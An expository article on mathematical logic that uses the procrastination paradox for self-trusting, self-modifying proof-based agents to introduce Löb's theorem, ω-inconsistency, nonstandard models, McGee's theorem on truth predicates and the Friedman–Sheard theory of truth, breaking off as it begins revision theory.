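# The procrastination paradox and ω-inconsistency in self-trusting agents

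## The button that is never pressed, and the logic needed to describe it

The procrastination paradox is a problem in mathematical logic about programs that act on proofs. Such a program takes an action only after finding a formal proof that the action meets a fixed standard, and it applies the same rule to rewriting itself or leaving itself unchanged. If it also accepts whatever its later versions prove, it can put off a task at every step, each time with a proof that a later version will do it. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) described the problem in 2013 while looking for a way to let a self-modifying agent approve its own successors. The paradox rests on a much older logical oddity called ω-inconsistency, after ω (omega), logicians' symbol for the sequence of natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. An ω-inconsistent theory can be free of contradiction, yet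 it proves that some number has a certain property and also proves, for each particular number, that it lacks that property.

### The argument about the button

Fallenstein and Soares (2014) give the paradox in its simplest form in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. An agent's only goal is to press a certain button, and it does not care when. At each time step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, its source code stays the same and it faces the same choice at the next step.

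The agent considers what would happen if it did not press the button now. Its successor runs the same program, so at the next step the successor will either press or decline. The program declines only when it has found an argument that some later version will press. The agent concludes that either the successor or a later version will press the button, so it loses nothing by waiting, and it waits. But the successor is in the same position with the same program, so it waits too, as does every version after it, and the button is never pressed. The paradox is named after people who always plan to do a piece of work later.

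The agent can confirm nearly all of this reasoning by reading its own source code. The exception is the step from "the successor has proved that a later version will press" to "a later version will press". The code shows that the successor will have a proof, but not that what the successor proves is true. For this step, the agent must assume "if S′ proves φ, then φ" for every statement φ, where S′ is the successor's formal theory. These axioms are called the trust schema, and one agent "trusts" another only in the sense that it has them available.

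In the formal version, a component called the suggester proposes an action together with a proof that the action has at least as much expected utility as a fallback action. A verifier checks the proof, and if the check fails, the agent carries out the fallback. For the button, the fallback is to press, pressing has value 1, and waiting has whatever value the same agent will obtain one step later. Adding the trust schema makes it possible to prove that waiting is at least as good as pressing. Fallenstein and Soares stress that the informal argument depends on hardly any of these details. It needs only enough trust in the successor's reasoning, whatever form that reasoning takes.

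The paradox also requires infinitely many steps. Suppose every agent knows that step 100 is the last. If the agent at step 100 has a consistent theory, it cannot prove that a later version will press the button, so it presses, and the earlier agents were right to rely on it. If there is no last step, each version relies on a later one to press the button, and no version ever has to press it.

### Proofs as numbers

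A formal theory S consists of axioms that a computer can recognise and rules of inference that a computer can check. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA. It has a few axioms for zero, successor ("plus one"), addition and multiplication, and an induction axiom for each formula φ: if φ(0) holds, and φ(n + 1) holds whenever φ(n) does, then φ holds of every number.

The formulas of PA are about numbers, but Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 how to use them to make statements about proofs. His method, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, assigns a number to each symbol, then encodes each string of symbols, and each string of formulas, as a single number. The code of a sentence φ is written ⌜φ⌝. A proof is a finite string of formulas, so it also has a code. A computer can check whether x codes a proof in S of the sentence with code y, and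 an arithmetical formula Prf_S(x, y) expresses this relation. For any particular pair of numbers, PA proves this formula if it is true of them and refutes it if it is false. The formula Prov_S(y) abbreviates "some x satisfies Prf_S(x, y)", which means that the sentence with code y has a proof in S.

A sentence of the form "some number passes a checkable test" is Σ1, and one of the form "every number passes a checkable test" is Π1. So Prov_S⌜φ⌝ is Σ1, while the consistency of S, written Con(S), is Π1 because it means that no number codes a proof in S of 0 = 1. If the agents are programs that always halt, "some version presses the button" is also Σ1.

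PA proves every true Σ1 sentence, since a search through the numbers eventually finds a suitable one, and the successful check is itself a proof. Such a search can't establish a Π1 sentence, because infinitely many numbers remain however many have been checked.

### Löb's theorem and the limits of trust

The remaining tool is the diagonal lemma, which allows a limited kind of self-reference in arithmetic. For any formula A(x) with one open slot, there is a sentence D such that S proves D ↔ A(⌜D⌝). To build D, let B(x) be the formula "inserting the number x into the open slot of the formula with code x gives a sentence whose code satisfies A". Let b be the code of B, and let D be B(b). Then D holds just when inserting b into the formula with code b gives a sentence whose code satisfies A. That sentence is D. People often say that D "says of itself" that it has property A. The Stanford Encyclopedia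 of Philosophy warns against relying on this phrase, because the lemma shows only that S proves the equivalence, not that its two sides have the same meaning.

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence that is provably equivalent to its own provability has a proof. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it does, by proving a more general theorem: if S proves Prov_S⌜A⌝ → A, then S proves A. *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of an online logic textbook, introduces the proof with a joke argument that Santa Claus exists. Let C be the sentence "if C is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose C is true. Then the conditional holds and its condition is met, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if C is true, Santa Claus exists. But that is C itself, so C is true, and Santa Claus exists. Philosophers call this argument Curry's paradox. Löb's proof follows the same steps with "provable"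 in place of "true", and with that change the argument is valid.

The proof uses three facts about a sufficiently strong S. Write □A for Prov_S⌜A⌝.

- If S proves A, then S proves □A.
- S proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- S proves □A → □□A.

Now suppose that S proves □A → A. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence L such that S proves L ↔ (□L → A). Then S proves each of the following:

1. □L → □(□L → A), from one half of the equivalence and the first two facts.
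2. □L → (□□L → □A), by the second fact.
3. □L → □A, since □L gives □□L by the third fact.
4. □L → A, by the supposition that □A → A.
5. L, since line 4 is the other side of the equivalence.
6. □L, by the first fact.
7. A, from lines 4 and 6.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows. If A is 0 = 1, the sentence □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent to Con(S), so if S proves its own consistency, S proves 0 = 1. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) puts this in terms of trust, saying that a proof system can trust itself about a statement only when it can already prove it.

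Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, shows why this is a problem for a machine that has to act. A machine M may perform some action once it has verified a sentence A. To speed things up, it builds an assistant that searches for proofs in the same theory S. When the assistant reports that it has found a proof of A, M cannot act on the report, because the report establishes only that A is provable, and M cannot infer A from that. It has to fetch the proof and check it line by line, even though it already knows the check will succeed. Letting M also act on "A is provable" does not help when M can prove only the disjunction "A, or A is provable", because it can infer neither half. Weaver credits this difficulty to Cameron Freer. Without trust, the button agent can prove roughly the same kind of disjunction, that either its successor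 presses the button or there is a proof that someone later will.

The diagonal lemma lets us add the trust schema to a single theory shared by the agent and its successor, but the resulting theory is inconsistent because it proves its own consistency. Fallenstein and Soares derive a more specific absurdity by applying Löb's theorem to the statement that a successor's action is at least as good as its fallback. The theory proves this statement for every possible action, which would make the fallback the worst policy there is.

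An agent that uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, has the opposite problem. Assuming ZFC is consistent, it does not prove the trust schema for itself, so the agent finds no proof that waiting is acceptable and presses the button as its fallback. That is the right result, but the missing schema also stops the agent from approving harmless rewrites of its own code. This limitation is the Löbian obstacle, and Fallenstein and Soares regard it as the way ZFC avoids the procrastination paradox. A remedy for the obstacle must not bring back the paradox.

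Löb's theorem restricts a theory's trust in itself, but it does not forbid a sequence of different theories S_0, S_1, S_2 and so on, each proving the trust schema for the next. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff published such a sequence in 2013. Fallenstein notes in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that its theories are consistent but unsound, meaning they are free of contradiction but prove some false statements. A consistent theory can be unsound in several ways.

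### Four properties a theory can have

Take theories whose language is that of arithmetic and nothing more. From weakest to strongest, the properties are these.

- **Consistent**: S does not prove 0 = 1, and hence proves no contradiction.
- **Σ1-sound**: every Σ1 sentence that S proves is true. Another name for this is 1-consistency.
- **ω-consistent**: there is no formula φ for which S proves φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on for every number, and also proves that some number lacks φ.
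- **Sound**: every sentence that S proves is true of the ordinary natural numbers.

Each property implies those above it. A sound theory is ω-consistent because φ cannot be true of every ordinary number and also false of one. To see why an ω-consistent theory is Σ1-sound, suppose S proves a false Σ1 sentence, "some number passes the test". Every number fails the test, and a finite computation that S can reproduce confirms each failure. So S proves that 0 fails, that 1 fails, and so on, but also that some number passes, which makes it ω-inconsistent. A Σ1-sound theory is consistent because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the false Σ1 ones.

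The button case is low on this scale. If the agents always halt and none ever presses the button, then a theory that proves "some version presses the button" has proved a false Σ1 sentence, the simplest kind of existence claim.

Gödel introduced ω-consistency in 1931 as a hypothesis for his first incompleteness theorem, and described it as much weaker than soundness. Salehi (2022) observes in *On Gödel’s “Much Weaker” Assumption* that Gödel never explained why it is weaker. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser proved a version of the theorem that assumes only consistency, so ω-consistency was no longer needed for its original purpose. The logician Craig Smoryński called it "pointless", but conceded that many proof theorists take it seriously.

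Salehi also gives a natural example of an ω-inconsistent theory. It is built from a weak arithmetic that lacks the induction axiom for some complicated formula φ, by adding the denial of that axiom. The resulting theory proves φ(0), and proves that φ(n + 1) holds whenever φ(n) does, so it proves φ(1), φ(2) and every later instance. But it also proves that φ fails for some number. Checking a theory's simple consequences is not enough to rule out ω-inconsistency. Salehi shows that for any fixed level of complexity, there is an ω-inconsistent theory for which every existence claim it proves at that level is true.

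### Arithmetic plus its own inconsistency

The clearest example is PA with the added axiom ¬Con(PA), which means that some number codes a proof in PA of 0 = 1. If PA is consistent, as nearly everyone assumes, this axiom is false.

However, PA together with ¬Con(PA) does not lead to a contradiction. If it did, PA alone would refute ¬Con(PA) and so prove Con(PA), which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

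The formula φ(x) means "x does not code a proof in PA of 0 = 1". PA contains no such proof, so φ holds for every number, and PA can prove each instance by a finite check. The extended theory therefore proves φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on, but by its extra axiom it also proves that φ fails for some number. The theory is consistent but ω-inconsistent. It is also not Σ1-sound, because the extra axiom is a false Σ1 sentence.

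These theorems do not yield a formal contradiction, because a proof has finitely many lines and can use only finitely many of the instances φ(0), φ(1), φ(2), and so on. However many it uses, the number that lacks φ might be larger than all the numbers covered. Deriving a contradiction would require the ω-rule, which concludes "every number has φ" from all the instances in a single step. The rule takes infinitely many premises, so no computer can apply it.

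A theory can prove that every instance of a statement is provable without proving the generalisation. Weaver shows this for PA with an argument that PA itself can carry out. If a number x does not code a proof of 0 = 1, a finite check confirms this, so φ(x) is provable. If x does code such a proof, PA is inconsistent and proves everything, including φ(x). PA therefore proves "for every x, PA proves φ(x)", but it does not prove "for every x, φ(x)", because that is Con(PA). An agent reasoning in PA can thus know that it is able to prove each instance and still be unable to assert the generalisation.

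If φ(x) is "version x does not press the button", the example has roughly the same structure as the procrastinating agent's situation. A consistent theory can prove, for each n = 0, 1, 2, …, that version n does not press the button, and also prove that some version does.

### Numbers after all the numbers

A model of a theory is a collection of objects, with a meaning for each symbol, in which all the axioms hold. The standard model of arithmetic contains only the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. By Gödel's completeness theorem, every consistent theory has a model, so PA plus ¬Con(PA) has one. It can't be the standard model, because ¬Con(PA) is false there.

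It contains an element c that satisfies Prf_PA(c, ⌜0 = 1⌝). This c cannot be an ordinary number, because the theory proves of each ordinary number that it does not satisfy the formula. PA also proves that anything not greater than 2 is 0, 1 or 2, and likewise for every other ordinary number, so c must be larger than all of them. The model starts with a copy of the ordinary numbers and continues with further elements, all larger than those in the copy. Models of this kind are called nonstandard.

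Everything the theory proves is true in this model. None of 0, 1, 2 and so on codes a proof of 0 = 1, but c does. However, c codes a "proof" only in the sense that it satisfies the arithmetical formula Prf_PA. The ordinary numbers that satisfy this formula are the codes of genuine, finite proofs. Seen from outside the model, c codes an infinitely long string of symbols, which nobody could write down and which does not show that PA is inconsistent. Likewise, in a nonstandard model of the button story, the button is pressed at a time step later than every step that any actual version of the agent reaches.

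PA's induction axioms allow these extra elements because they cover only properties that a formula of arithmetic can express. Suppose some formula held of exactly the ordinary numbers in the model. It would hold of zero, and of n + 1 whenever it held of n, so by induction it would hold of every element, including c. But c is not an ordinary number. Since the model contains c and satisfies all the axioms, no formula of arithmetic can separate the ordinary numbers from the extra elements.

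Even a theory whose axioms are all true can have nonstandard models. Thoralf Skolem constructed such models in the 1930s, and one way to get them is to add to PA a new name c and the axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. A proof of a contradiction could use only finitely many of these axioms, and any finite number of them hold in the ordinary numbers if c names a large enough one. So the whole set is consistent and has a model. The same reasoning shows that every purely arithmetical sentence the theory proves is true. Yet the theory is ω-inconsistent, since it proves of each number that it is not c and also proves that something is c. A theory with vocabulary beyond arithmetic can therefore be ω-inconsistent even if every arithmetical sentence it proves is true. A truth predicate, the subject of Vann McGee's 1985 theorem, is extra vocabulary of this kind.

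### No standard model, but no ω-inconsistency

An ω-inconsistent theory never has a standard model. The standard model contains only the ordinary numbers, so if φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and the rest are true in it, "some number lacks φ" is false. But a theory without a standard model can still be ω-consistent, as Georg Kreisel showed in 1955 in a short review of a paper by Henkin.

*A question about ω-consistent theories* (Isaacson, 2009) gives the argument. Let S be a sound theory. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence K that is provably equivalent to "S plus K is ω-inconsistent". Suppose S plus K is ω-inconsistent. Then K is true, and adding a true sentence to a sound theory leaves it sound. But every sound theory is ω-consistent, which contradicts the supposition. So S plus K is ω-consistent. K is therefore false, and the standard model is not a model of S plus K.

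The false sentence K has to be fairly complicated. It has the form "there is an x such that for every y there is a z" followed by a checkable test, which logicians call Σ3. Salehi proves that no simpler example is possible, because every Σ1, Π1, Σ2, Π2 or Π3 sentence that an ω-consistent theory proves is true. (Π3 sentences alternate in the same way but begin with "for every".) An ω-consistent theory can therefore prove false sentences, but not about whether a program halts or a button is pressed.

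In *The Procrastination Paradox*, a note from a December 2013 MIRI workshop, Yudkowsky reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that if each theory in an infinite series proves the soundness of the next, all of them have only nonstandard models. Kreisel's example shows that having only nonstandard models is a weaker property than ω-inconsistency. To establish ω-inconsistency, one must also find a formula for which the theory proves each instance but also proves that the generalisation is false. The obvious candidate is "version n does not press the button".

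## McGee's 1985 theorem on truth predicates

McGee (1985), in *How truthlike can a predicate be?*, found a formula of this kind in theories that contain a truth predicate for their own language. He proved that a few laws of truth that look harmless together make any theory containing them ω-inconsistent. The proof is short and needs little beyond the diagonal lemma.

### What Tarski's theorem leaves open

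The most obvious law of truth is the T-schema, Tr⌜φ⌝ ↔ φ, for every sentence φ. For example, "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. In the 1930s Alfred Tarski proved that no consistent theory containing basic arithmetic proves every instance of the schema for its own language. By the diagonal lemma, the theory proves λ ↔ ¬Tr⌜λ⌝ for some sentence λ, called the liar. Combined with the schema's instance for λ, Tr⌜λ⌝ ↔ λ, this gives the contradiction Tr⌜λ⌝ ↔ ¬Tr⌜λ⌝.

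Tarski's remedy was to split truth into levels. One predicate applies only to sentences without any truth predicate, a second applies to sentences that contain at most the first, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* (2005) explains that the T-schema is safe at the first level, because adding it to PA yields no new arithmetical theorems. But it is weak, since its instances do not imply general laws such as "a conjunction is true if both its parts are". To prove these laws, logicians adopt the clauses of Tarski's definition of truth as axioms. One clause makes a negation true exactly when the negated sentence is not, and another makes "for all n, φ(n)" true exactly when all its instances are.

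The levels are awkward to use. In *What Theories of Truth Should be Like (but Cannot be)*, Leitgeb (2007) imagines someone who wants to call Caesar's last sentence true without knowing what it was. The speaker needs the first truth predicate if Caesar was talking about Brutus, and a higher one if he was talking about the truth of some other sentence, but has no way to tell which. Saul Kripke argued along these lines in 1975, and many logicians have since looked for a single predicate that applies to every sentence, including those that contain it. A classical theory of this kind has to give up part of the T-schema, and McGee wanted to know how much it could keep.

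Richard Montague proved in 1963 that half of the schema, Tr⌜φ⌝ → φ, is inconsistent with necessitation, the rule that lets a theory pass from a proved sentence φ to Tr⌜φ⌝. Halbach and Rossi (2024) include this result among their basic paradoxes in *Syntax, Truth, Paradox*. If the liar sentence λ is true, then λ holds by the axiom, so λ is not true. The theory therefore proves that λ is not true. Since this is equivalent to λ, the theory also proves λ, and by necessitation it proves that λ is true, which is a contradiction.

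The other half, φ → Tr⌜φ⌝, is inconsistent with the principle that a sentence and its negation are never both true. If λ holds, then λ is true by the axiom and untrue by the equivalence λ ↔ ¬Tr⌜λ⌝, which is a contradiction. So ¬λ holds, and λ is true by the equivalence. But ¬λ is also true by the axiom, which violates the principle.

McGee showed in 1992 that keeping as many instances of the T-schema as consistency allows does not settle which instances to keep. Let φ be any sentence that the theory does not refute, and use the diagonal lemma to find a δ with δ ↔ (Tr⌜δ⌝ ↔ φ). By propositional logic, the T-schema's instance for δ is then equivalent to φ. Accepting one more instance can therefore amount to accepting any sentence the theory does not refute. Chartier (2011) notes in *Tarski's Threat to the T-Schema* that there are a great many maximal consistent sets of instances and that they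 are incompatible with one another. It is therefore more useful to ask which general laws of truth can hold together.

### The theorem

*How truthlike can a predicate be?* answers part of this question. Let S be a theory in the language of arithmetic with the extra symbol Tr, and suppose that S meets these conditions:

- **Arithmetic and logic**: S contains Robinson arithmetic, which is roughly PA without induction, and is closed under first-order logic.
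- **Necessitation**: if S proves φ, then S proves Tr⌜φ⌝.
- **Consistency of truth**: S proves Tr⌜¬φ⌝ → ¬Tr⌜φ⌝.
- **Modus ponens for truth**: S proves Tr⌜φ → ψ⌝ → (Tr⌜φ⌝ → Tr⌜ψ⌝).
- **Generalisation**: S proves that if Tr⌜φ(n)⌝ for every n, then Tr⌜for all n, φ(n)⌝.

Then S is ω-inconsistent.

Here φ and ψ can be any sentences, including ones that contain Tr. In the generalisation principle, ⌜φ(n)⌝ is the code of the sentence obtained by substituting the numeral for n into φ.

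The last three principles follow from Tarski's clauses when φ and ψ are purely arithmetical. None of them allows the inference from Tr⌜φ⌝ to φ. Necessitation allows the reverse inference, but only for sentences that S has already proved. Because it is a rule and not an axiom, it does not apply to a sentence merely assumed within a proof. These restrictions block both contradictions with λ, and there are consistent theories that meet every condition, the best known of which is the Friedman–Sheard theory. McGee noted that Kripke had already alluded to similar work by Harvey Friedman.

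### The proof

The argument uses a sentence (S) related to the liar. In Halbach and Rossi's informal description, (S) amounts to the claim that at least one sentence in this infinite list is not true: (S); "(S) is true"; "'(S) is true' is true"; and so on. The formal version below follows Stern's *A Note on McGee's ω-Inconsistency Result* (2017).

Start with any sentence φ and put truth predicates in front of it. Level 0 is φ itself, level 1 is Tr⌜φ⌝, level 2 is Tr⌜Tr⌜φ⌝⌝, and each further level adds one more Tr. A computer can carry out this operation, so arithmetic can describe the function f that takes n and ⌜φ⌝ to the code of the level-n sentence. Now define a new predicate:

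Tr^ω⌜φ⌝ means "for every n, Tr(f(n, ⌜φ⌝))".

In words, φ is true at every finite level. For example, "2 + 2 = 4" should meet this condition, since it is true, it is true that it is true, and so on. Two lemmas hold for every φ.

**Lemma 1.** S proves Tr^ω⌜φ⌝ → Tr⌜φ⌝. This is the case n = 0.

**Lemma 2.** S proves Tr^ω⌜φ⌝ → Tr⌜Tr^ω⌜φ⌝⌝. Suppose that the sentence at every level is true. Then for every n, the level-(n + 1) sentence, which is "the level-n sentence is true", is true. By the generalisation principle, "for every n, the level-n sentence is true" is true, and that sentence is Tr^ω⌜φ⌝.

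Lemma 2 works only if the sentence at level n + 1 is the exact instance that the generalisation principle requires, not just an equivalent sentence. Chartier ensures this by using the diagonal lemma to define the relation between a level and its sentence, so that the sentence at level n + 1 is literally "whatever is at level n is true".

The diagonal lemma also provides a sentence γ that is provably equivalent to "γ is not true at every finite level". S proves each of these lines:

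1. γ ↔ ¬Tr^ω⌜γ⌝, by the diagonal lemma.
2. Tr⌜γ⌝ → Tr⌜¬Tr^ω⌜γ⌝⌝, from line 1 by necessitation and modus ponens for truth.
3. Tr⌜γ⌝ → ¬Tr⌜Tr^ω⌜γ⌝⌝, by the consistency of truth.
4. Tr⌜γ⌝ → ¬Tr^ω⌜γ⌝, by Lemma 2.
5. Tr^ω⌜γ⌝ → Tr⌜γ⌝, by Lemma 1.
6. ¬Tr^ω⌜γ⌝, because lines 4 and 5 show that Tr^ω⌜γ⌝ implies its own negation.
7. γ, from lines 1 and 6.

Since S has proved γ, repeated necessitation lets it prove Tr⌜γ⌝, Tr⌜Tr⌜γ⌝⌝, Tr⌜Tr⌜Tr⌜γ⌝⌝⌝, and so on. So for each particular n, S proves that the level-n sentence of γ is true. But by line 6, S also proves that for some n the level-n sentence is not true, which is what γ amounts to. The formula Tr(f(n, ⌜γ⌝)) therefore makes S ω-inconsistent.

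No finite part of the list contradicts line 6. As with PA plus ¬Con(PA), the exception in any model of S is a nonstandard element c. Inside the model, f(c, ⌜γ⌝) codes γ with c truth predicates in front of it, which corresponds to no finite string of symbols.

Leitgeb regards this as a serious defect. A theory of truth is supposed to be about sentences, which are finite strings, and if it rules out the ordinary numbers, it can't be interpreted as being about those strings. Halbach and Rossi conclude that a consistency proof does not by itself show that a theory of truth has escaped paradox, because the theory may still rule out its intended model or make its truth predicate trivial.

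### Which assumptions do the work

The proof uses the consistency of truth only at line 3. Stern notes that ω-consistent theories with all the other properties exist. In the simplest one, Tr applies to every number, so every sentence counts as true. The ordinary numbers are then a model of the remaining assumptions, and γ is false. But this Tr is unsuitable as a truth predicate because it applies even to "0 = 1".

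The proof also uses generalisation only once, in Lemma 2, and dropping it leaves a more reasonable theory. In the weakest theory that satisfies the other conditions, Tr⌜φ⌝ can be read as "this theory proves φ". Necessitation then holds by definition. The theorems are closed under modus ponens, and no theorem has a negation that is also a theorem, since the theory is part of the consistent Friedman–Sheard theory. So the theory is true of the ordinary numbers. However, every instance of a formula can be "true" while the generalisation is not, just as PA can prove every instance of a statement without proving the statement.

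*Visibility Theory* (2026) describes a system that avoids the problem this way. It replaces the truth predicate with a "visibility" predicate, for which the generalisation principle (also called the Barcan formula) fails. McGee's argument therefore does not apply to the system, which has to give up the form of one of its own axioms that applies inside the visibility predicate.

Line 2 requires modus ponens for truth to move the equivalence between γ and ¬Tr^ω⌜γ⌝ inside the truth predicate. Dropping this principle does not seem like an improvement, because a theory without it could prove two sentences equivalent and still count only one of them as true.

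Most of the well-known alternatives give up necessitation, which the proof uses both at line 2 and to produce the endless list. Kripke's 1975 construction starts with every statement about truth undefined. At the first stage it settles statements about the truth of arithmetical sentences, at the next, statements about those, and so on through infinitely many stages until nothing changes. The liar sentence λ never receives a value. Solomon Feferman later gave axioms for the result. The ordinary numbers remain a model, and the three principles about truth all hold. However, the theory uses classical logic and so proves "λ or not λ", although neither half receives a value and the disjunction does not count as true.

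A variant called supervaluation repairs this case by counting every classical logical truth as true. Leitgeb describes its drawback as a loss of compositionality, because "λ or not λ" is true but neither λ nor ¬λ is. Necessitation, one of McGee's conditions, still fails because the theory proves ¬Tr⌜λ⌝, which is equivalent to λ, and so proves both λ and that λ is not true.

Finally, one can change the logic. Line 6 negates Tr^ω⌜γ⌝ on the grounds that it implies its own negation, a step that can fail in a logic without the law of excluded middle. Hartry Field developed a theory of this sort that keeps every instance of the T-schema and has a standard model. To do this, he interprets "if and only if" using a new conditional that obeys weaker laws than the classical one. For example, "if A, then if B then C" no longer implies "if A and B, then C". But changing the logic does not always avoid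 the problem. Fjellstad derives a non-classical variant of McGee's result from a quantifier principle that follows from rules proposed by Elia Zardini.

### The same result from Löb's theorem

The proof of Löb's theorem used three facts about provability. Two of them have counterparts for Tr among McGee's assumptions, necessitation and modus ponens for truth. McGee does not assume the counterpart of the third, Tr⌜φ⌝ → Tr⌜Tr⌜φ⌝⌝. If S also proved this, S would be inconsistent outright. S proves 0 ≠ 1, so by necessitation and the consistency of truth it proves ¬Tr⌜0 = 1⌝. It therefore proves Tr⌜0 = 1⌝ → 0 = 1, and by Löb's theorem for Tr it would prove 0 = 1.

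The predicate Tr^ω almost makes up for the missing fact. Lemma 2 takes us from Tr^ω⌜φ⌝ to Tr⌜Tr^ω⌜φ⌝⌝, and what Löb's theorem requires is Tr^ω⌜Tr^ω⌜φ⌝⌝. Stern shows that the ω-rule closes the gap. If we add this rule to S, Tr^ω satisfies all three of Löb's conditions:

- If S proves φ, repeated necessitation proves the sentence at each level true, and the ω-rule collects these theorems into Tr^ω⌜φ⌝.
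- Modus ponens for truth, with necessitation, carries an implication through any given number of levels. The ω-rule again covers all levels at once, giving Tr^ω⌜φ → ψ⌝ → (Tr^ω⌜φ⌝ → Tr^ω⌜ψ⌝).
- Lemma 2 gives Tr^ω⌜φ⌝ → Tr⌜Tr^ω⌜φ⌝⌝. Applying necessitation to the lemma itself, and then modus ponens for truth, gives Tr⌜Tr^ω⌜φ⌝⌝ → Tr⌜Tr⌜Tr^ω⌜φ⌝⌝⌝. By chaining such steps we can reach any level, and the ω-rule then yields Tr^ω⌜φ⌝ → Tr^ω⌜Tr^ω⌜φ⌝⌝.

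This argument does not use McGee's assumption that truth is consistent, so Löb's theorem holds for Tr^ω in any theory with his other assumptions and the ω-rule. If such a theory proves Tr^ω⌜φ⌝ → φ, it proves φ.

By the consistency of truth, S proves ¬Tr⌜0 = 1⌝, and by Lemma 1 it proves ¬Tr^ω⌜0 = 1⌝. So it proves Tr^ω⌜0 = 1⌝ → 0 = 1 and, by Löb's theorem, it proves 0 = 1. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem with "true at every finite level" in place of "provable". A consistent theory with the ω-rule cannot prove that 0 = 1 is not true at some finite level. The diagonal sentence is also the same. When A is 0 = 1, the sentence L from Löb's proof satisfies L ↔ (Tr^ω⌜L⌝ → 0 = 1), which is equivalent to L ↔ ¬Tr^ω⌜L⌝.

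Stern calls McGee's theorem a direct corollary of Löb's, but McGee's original proof shows slightly more. The derivation through Löb's theorem uses the ω-rule to prove L, applies necessitation to L, and then uses the ω-rule again. On its own, this shows only that S becomes inconsistent when we add the ω-rule to its other rules. McGee's proof derives γ without the ω-rule and then reaches a contradiction by applying the rule once, to one explicit formula, which is what ω-inconsistency requires.

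Stern also describes the link in terms of possible worlds, following work by Volker Halbach, Hannes Leitgeb and Philip Welch. Tr⌜φ⌝ holds at a world when φ holds at every world one step away, and Tr^ω⌜φ⌝ holds there when φ holds at every world reachable in one or more steps. Löb's theorem applies to Tr^ω and not to Tr because the many-step relation is always transitive, while the one-step relation need not be.

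Stern learned after drafting the note that Leitgeb had made essentially the same point in *Theories of truth which have no standard models* (2001). Logicians already knew of several consistent theories of truth with no standard model, and Leitgeb argued more broadly that the proofs all share one structure. McGee's theorem, for instance, parallels Stephen Yablo's paradox, which concerns an infinite list of sentences, each equivalent to the claim that all the later ones are untrue.

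Leitgeb also added a new case that does not assume the consistency of truth. His system has Robinson arithmetic, necessitation, modus ponens for truth and generalisation. It adds the converse of necessitation, which lets one infer φ from a proved Tr⌜φ⌝, and the axiom Tr⌜Tr⌜φ⌝⌝ → Tr⌜φ⌝.

Once we add the ω-rule, Löb's theorem shows that this system proves every sentence. Take any sentence ψ. By Lemma 1, Tr^ω⌜Tr⌜ψ⌝⌝ implies Tr⌜Tr⌜ψ⌝⌝, which by the new axiom implies Tr⌜ψ⌝. So the system proves Tr^ω⌜φ⌝ → φ, where φ is Tr⌜ψ⌝. Löb's theorem then gives Tr⌜ψ⌝, and the converse of necessitation gives ψ. Since ψ could be 0 = 1, the system is inconsistent. Dropping the consistency of truth therefore protects a theory only if its other laws of truth are weak enough.

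## The Friedman–Sheard theory, revision sequences and the dispute over ω-inconsistency

McGee's theorem matters partly because one of the most natural theories of truth in classical logic meets all its conditions. In *An axiomatic approach to self-referential truth*, Friedman and Sheard (1987) studied which combinations of truth principles are consistent. Logicians now call one of the consistent combinations FS and usually state it with axioms that Volker Halbach gave in 1994.

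### The axioms and rules of FS

FS contains PA, with induction axioms that also cover formulas containing Tr. In the axioms for truth, A and B can be any sentences, with or without Tr:

- **Arithmetic**: Tr applies to a simple arithmetical sentence such as 2 + 2 = 4 exactly when the sentence is correct.
- **Negation**: Tr⌜¬A⌝ ↔ ¬Tr⌜A⌝.
- **And, or**: Tr⌜A ∧ B⌝ ↔ (Tr⌜A⌝ ∧ Tr⌜B⌝), and likewise for "or".
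- **All, some**: Tr⌜for all n, A(n)⌝ ↔ for all n, Tr⌜A(n)⌝, and likewise for "some".

These are the clauses of Tarski's definition without the restriction to arithmetical sentences. FS adds the rule of necessitation and its converse, co-necessitation, which leads from a proof of Tr⌜A⌝ to A.

FS meets McGee's conditions, so it is ω-inconsistent. It has more arithmetic than he needs, and necessitation is one of its rules. The negation axiom, read from left to right, is the consistency of truth. The axiom for "all", read from right to left, is the generalisation principle. Modus ponens for truth follows from the axioms for "or" and negation. Since A → B abbreviates ¬A ∨ B, these axioms imply that if A → B is true, either A is not true or B is. If A is also true, B must be.

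The axioms cover every way of building a sentence except applying the truth predicate, so they do not settle when a sentence of the form Tr⌜A⌝ is true. The axiom Tr⌜Tr⌜A⌝⌝ ↔ Tr⌜A⌝ would fill this gap, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it is inconsistent with the negation axiom. The liar sentence λ is equivalent to ¬Tr⌜λ⌝. By necessitation and modus ponens for truth, Tr⌜λ⌝ is therefore equivalent to Tr⌜¬Tr⌜λ⌝⌝, and by the negation axiom, to ¬Tr⌜Tr⌜λ⌝⌝. The extra axiom would make this equivalent to ¬Tr⌜λ⌝, a contradiction. Feferman's theory, KF, keeps the extra axiom and gives up the negation axiom, while FS does the opposite. The two rules of FS partly make up for the loss, but they apply only to sentences already proved in FS.

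The negation axiom implies that exactly one of the liar sentence λ and its negation ¬λ is true, but FS proves neither, because it is consistent. If it proved λ, necessitation would give Tr⌜λ⌝, which contradicts λ. If it proved ¬λ, which is equivalent to Tr⌜λ⌝, co-necessitation would give λ, which contradicts ¬λ.

### Truth by repeated revision

The models that best explain FS come from the revision theory of truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth*, Hans Herzberger and Anil Gupta arrived at the idea independently, and it first appeared in print in 1982. Gupta and Nuel Belnap's 1993 book is the standard account.

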